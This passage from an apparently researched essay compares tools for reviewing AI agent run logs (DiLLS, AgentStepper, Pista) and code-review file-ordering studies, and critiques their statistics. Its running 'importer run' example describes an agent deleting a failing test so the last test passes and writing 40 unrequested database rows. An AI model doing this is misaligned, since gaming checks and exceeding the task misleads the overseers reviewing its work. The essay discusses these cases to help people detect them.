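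Much of this information isn't in an ordinary log. The software prompts the agents during the run to report their plans and judge their own progress, and a language model writes some of the summaries afterwards.

In the experiment, 12 developers each examined two failed runs for 20 minutes, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log. Three developers examined each run with DiLLS, and three others examined it with the log. The runs came from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with five agents, which had given wrong answers to research questions. One question was how many more questions about dogs than about owners appeared in a table in a scientific article.

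| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Share of failures that all three people found | 20% | 58% |
| Share of failures that only one person found | 50% | 17% |
| Confidence in the findings, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |

The differences in failures found and in confidence were statistically significant, and participants reported a lower mental workload with DiLLS. They improved most clearly at finding unsuitable plans and skipped actions. With the log, participants tended to get lost in the details once they had understood the plan, and one described constantly scrolling back and forth to compare the details with the plan.

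Levels plausibly help reviewers find skipped actions. A skipped action leaves no step in the log, so a reader can notice it only by comparing the plan with what happened. DiLLS puts the plan and the status side by side. One participant said he had never realised agents could start the next action without carrying out the previous one. However, DiLLS takes its plan from the agents, so it can't show a check that they never planned. In the importer run, the agent never planned to find out which date format the invoices used, so a table of its plans would have no row for that check.

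The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from grouping. The chronological log had no summaries, status marks or progress reports from the agents. Nine of the 12 participants said the status of the actions helped them decide where to look. A list of steps in log order with the same summaries and marks might have helped almost as much. Researchers would have to add that list as a third condition to measure the effect of grouping alone.

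Sheng and colleagues also had no independent list of the true failures. They asked participants to support each failure with evidence, but some of the extra failures reported may still have been false alarms. The higher agreement doesn't rule this out, because three people who see the same misleading mark can easily make the same mistake. The paper also describes the agreement figures as measuring consistency in the types of failure, so two people may count as agreeing when they had different steps in mind.

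One participant came across a misleading mark. The agents had recorded progress after finding an article's web address, but they had already got that far under the previous plan. She opened the details because she was curious about the mark, and discovered that the agents hadn't taken their earlier work into account. A reviewer who trusted the mark would have had no reason to open that group.

Epperson and colleagues compared two displays that had more in common. Six people looked for errors in two failed Magentic-One runs of 71 and 90 messages. They used the full version of a tool called AGDebugger for one run and, for the other, a version without its overview or the option to edit a message and rerun the agents from there. Both versions let people read the same messages. The overview shows every message in order as a small rectangle, which users can colour by type, sender or recipient.

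Epperson and colleagues judged the descriptions of errors equally good in both conditions, but they don't give counts, and six people are too few to rule out a difference. The overview doesn't summarise or label groups of messages, so people still had to read the messages themselves. Participants with the full version first tried an edit after about 10 of the 15 minutes, on average. Colouring messages by sender may help people find their way around a run without helping them much to understand what went wrong.

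Finding errors also didn't guarantee knowing which step to change. Eight other people received the first group's list of errors and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the right answer by editing messages. This resembles the test for an originating error in which someone replaces a step and lets the agent continue. Only two of the eight succeeded, both by changing an early message. One of them told the agents to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading from it. Late edits may have failed because the earlier messages were still in the model's context and influenced it more than the edited one, so a failed late edit doesn't prove that the error was earlier.

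### Displays that show what each step changed

In the AgentStepper experiment, Hutter and Pradel gave six people raw logs, which they all read in an ordinary code editor, and gave six others the AgentStepper display. The first task was to understand a run in which an agent had to add income tracking to a personal finance program but got stuck repeating the same edit. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions, such as which packages the agent had installed and how its last four changes were related. The group with logs scored 64% and the group with AgentStepper scored 67%, a negligible difference because scores varied widely within both groups.

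The other two tasks produced a much larger difference. Participants had 12 minutes per task to find out why a run had failed. Those with logs found the cause in two of 12 attempts (17%), while those with AgentStepper found it in six of 10 (60%). The AgentStepper group had only 10 attempts because Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the agents.

Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference on both tasks, but the samples are too small to support that firmly. On each task, one of six people succeeded with logs and three of five with AgentStepper. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference may well be real, but confirming it would take a larger experiment.

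The causes were also bugs in the agent program that connects the model to its tools, rather than mistakes by an agent. In one run, a bug kept the agent's edits from reaching the code, while the tool reported success each time. AgentStepper displays the code changes after every tool call, so users could see that there weren't any, whereas the log contained only the success message. This is good evidence for recording what each step changed, which grouping by resource depends on. It is weaker evidence for any particular grouping, especially since AgentStepper also added a one-sentence summary of every message and put the model's messages and the tools' messages in separate columns.

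In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested Pista, an Excel agent that groups its work by what changes. Pista pauses after it changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It puts all the smaller operations needed for that change into one group. In an earlier study with eight people, participants found very small groups tedious and groups with too many operations hard to check.

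Reviewers can use the same idea to divide a finished log into groups. If a group ends at every step that changes or sends something, the importer run has the groups 1–6, 7–9, 10–11, 12, 13–14, 15–16, 17–18, 19 and 20. Every group except the last contains exactly one change, so its label can name that change. The failing test at step 13 is also in the same group as its deletion at step 14. The main disadvantage is that each edit to parser.py ends a group, so the test run that checks the edit is in the next group.

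Pista also shows users the formula behind a change instead of highlighting every cell the formula fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks one formula. A display of agent runs could similarly describe 40 new database rows as one import and show the command that wrote them.

Sixteen people each did one spreadsheet task with Pista and one with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. An average of 2.12 issues were found per session with Pista and 1.75 with the ordinary agent. These figures include issues that the software flagged as well as those that people noticed, and Sabouri and colleagues don't report a significance test for the difference. People completed 53% of the required subtasks with Pista and 50% with the ordinary agent.

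Pista more clearly improved participants' understanding. The researchers counted an average of 4.38 relevant points in participants' explanations of what Pista had done and why, compared with 2.94 for the ordinary agent, a statistically significant difference. Explanations of Pista covered more of the procedure and the logic of the formulas, while those of the ordinary agent concentrated on its errors.

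The experiment by Sabouri and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that people need to take part while an agent works and that better reviews afterwards aren't enough. Pista differed from the ordinary agent in its pauses, explanations, visible formulas, suggested questions and options for correcting a step. Nobody reviewed the same steps with the same explanations after the work had finished, so the benefit might have come from the groups and explanations rather than the timing.

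### When confidence rises more than accuracy

A display can make people feel that they are reviewing a run well without making their conclusions much more accurate. In the AgentStepper experiment, participants with the display rated their own performance on the comprehension task significantly better than participants with logs did, but the two groups scored nearly the same. Across all three tasks, average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with logs. Lower frustration is a benefit in itself, but it shouldn't count as evidence that reviewers missed less.

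One Pista user trusted it enough to feel less need to check its work thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is if the agent's work is correct. If a group called "Get the last test to pass" contains a deleted test, the same trust leads the reviewer to leave the group closed. The experiments with medical records point to a similar limit, since a better arrangement helped doctors find information faster but didn't make their answers more complete.

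Some of the extra confidence in DiLLS may have been justified. Participants said that the levels helped them see which parts of a run they had already examined, which a reader of a plain log has to remember. Displays could help by marking each group the reviewer has opened and showing how many steps remain unread. This would also make it harder for reviewers to think they had read a group's steps when they had only read a plausible label.

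### The order of files in code review

A code reviewer usually sees a list of changed files, which resembles a run grouped by resource. Popular tools sort this list alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an online experiment on whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. The researchers put two unrelated defects into two files and had 106 participants review the change. Some participants saw one of these files first and the other last, and the rest saw the two in swapped positions.

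The file's position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the chance of finding the defect divided by the chance of missing it, so the share of reviewers who found it fell by less than 64%. If half of the reviewers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last, and if 80% would find it in the first, about 59% would in the last.

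The researchers also analysed comments on 219,476 proposed changes from 138 Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the number of lines added. This suggests that position affects everyday reviews as well as experiments, although a comment doesn't always mean that the reviewer found a defect.

Alphabetical order would work poorly for the importer run because the harmless changelog would be near the top, while the 40 database rows and the deleted test would be in the last two groups. The eight resources would appear as bug report, changelog, ci.yml, lockfile, parser.py, remote repository, staging database and test file. A list this short probably wouldn't tire anyone, but a long run can involve hundreds of files. Putting the resources with the most serious changes first would help, if the software can recognise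 which changes are serious.

Developers seem to want files in an order other than alphabetical. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, most with long experience of code review. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal, while 53.9% considered it suboptimal and the rest were neutral. Even so, 42.4% usually followed it. Among GitHub users, 30.0% started with the most important files, and 15.2% read related files together. Those who accepted alphabetical order often valued its predictability or said order hardly matters for small changes.

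The survey is less informative about missed errors. Rahman and colleagues asked whether the order of files had ever affected respondents' ability to find bugs. They report that 63.9% were concerned or uncertain, but only about 8% answered "yes" and the rest of that group answered "maybe". People can't easily know which bugs they missed, so their opinions can't replace an experiment.

Several developers complained that alphabetical order separates code from its tests, which makes it hard to see whether the tests cover a change. One described writing a comment, then reaching a file that made it irrelevant. Grouping a run by resource can cause both problems, as it does with the edits to parser.py and the tests that follow them. About 41% of the respondents reordered files in their heads or with other software, so if a display offers only one order, many reviewers are likely to do the same.

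A default order influences people to varying degrees. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work by Baum and colleagues, who found that reviewers tend to start at the top of the list. They also cite a study by Bouraffa and colleagues of more than 23,000 proposed changes, in which the comments were not in alphabetical order in 44.6% of cases. Together with the experiment, these findings suggest that a sensible default order matters a good deal, but that some reviewers will ignore it.

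### How reviewing a run differs from code review

A tool can rearrange the files in a code change without losing anything because they have no natural order. A display that sorts the resources in a run by importance loses the order of the steps unless it keeps step numbers or links to the log.

Code reviewers also look at the final state of the files. They don't see changes that the author later undid or changes outside the project's files, so no file order would reveal the database rows in the importer run.

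Participants in the experiment on file position looked for defects in code, but a side effect may be good code that nobody requested, so the reviewer has to compare each change with the task. Attention probably still falls towards the end of a long list, but the drop could be smaller or larger than in the experiment. It might be smaller because an unexpected file name can be enough to raise suspicion. It might be larger because the display hides the steps until the reviewer opens a group, and because runs tend to be longer than code changes, which gives attention more time to fade.

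### Which grouping suits which error

The table compares the three groupings for four kinds of problem, all of which occur in the importer run. The omitted check is the agent's failure to find out which date format the invoices use. The last row covers results that make sense only if the reviewer knows about an earlier step, such as the wrong dates in the database.

Each entry has one of three marks. "Agent runs" means researchers measured something close to the claim on the work of AI agents, "elsewhere" means they measured it with films or code, and "inferred" means the claim follows from how the grouping works but hasn't been tested directly.

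Both entries marked "agent runs" need some caution. The entry for omitted checks is based on the skipped actions in DiLLS, which also had summaries and status marks. It applies only to checks that the agent had planned. The entry for unrequested changes is based on Caper, which lists the effects of a command. The reader in that experiment was a language model, which judged one command at a time. Neither experiment changed the grouping alone.

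| Problem | By subgoal | By time | By resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong assumption | Can put the assumption near the test that exposes it (inferred) | Looks like normal progress (inferred) | Looks like an ordinary edit to an expected file (inferred) |
| Omitted check | Shows a planned action that never started (agent runs) | Leaves no visible gap (inferred) | Can show a changed file that the agent never read or tested afterwards (inferred) |
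| Unrequested change | A label can make it seem part of the task (inferred) | Easy to see in a very small group and easy to miss in a large one (inferred) | Lists what the change affected (agent runs), but reviewers may miss problems late in the list (elsewhere) |
| Result explained by an earlier step | Puts both steps together if they serve the same subgoal (inferred) | Keeps their order, but a boundary between them can make the earlier step harder to remember (elsewhere) | Puts both steps together if they use the same resource (inferred) |
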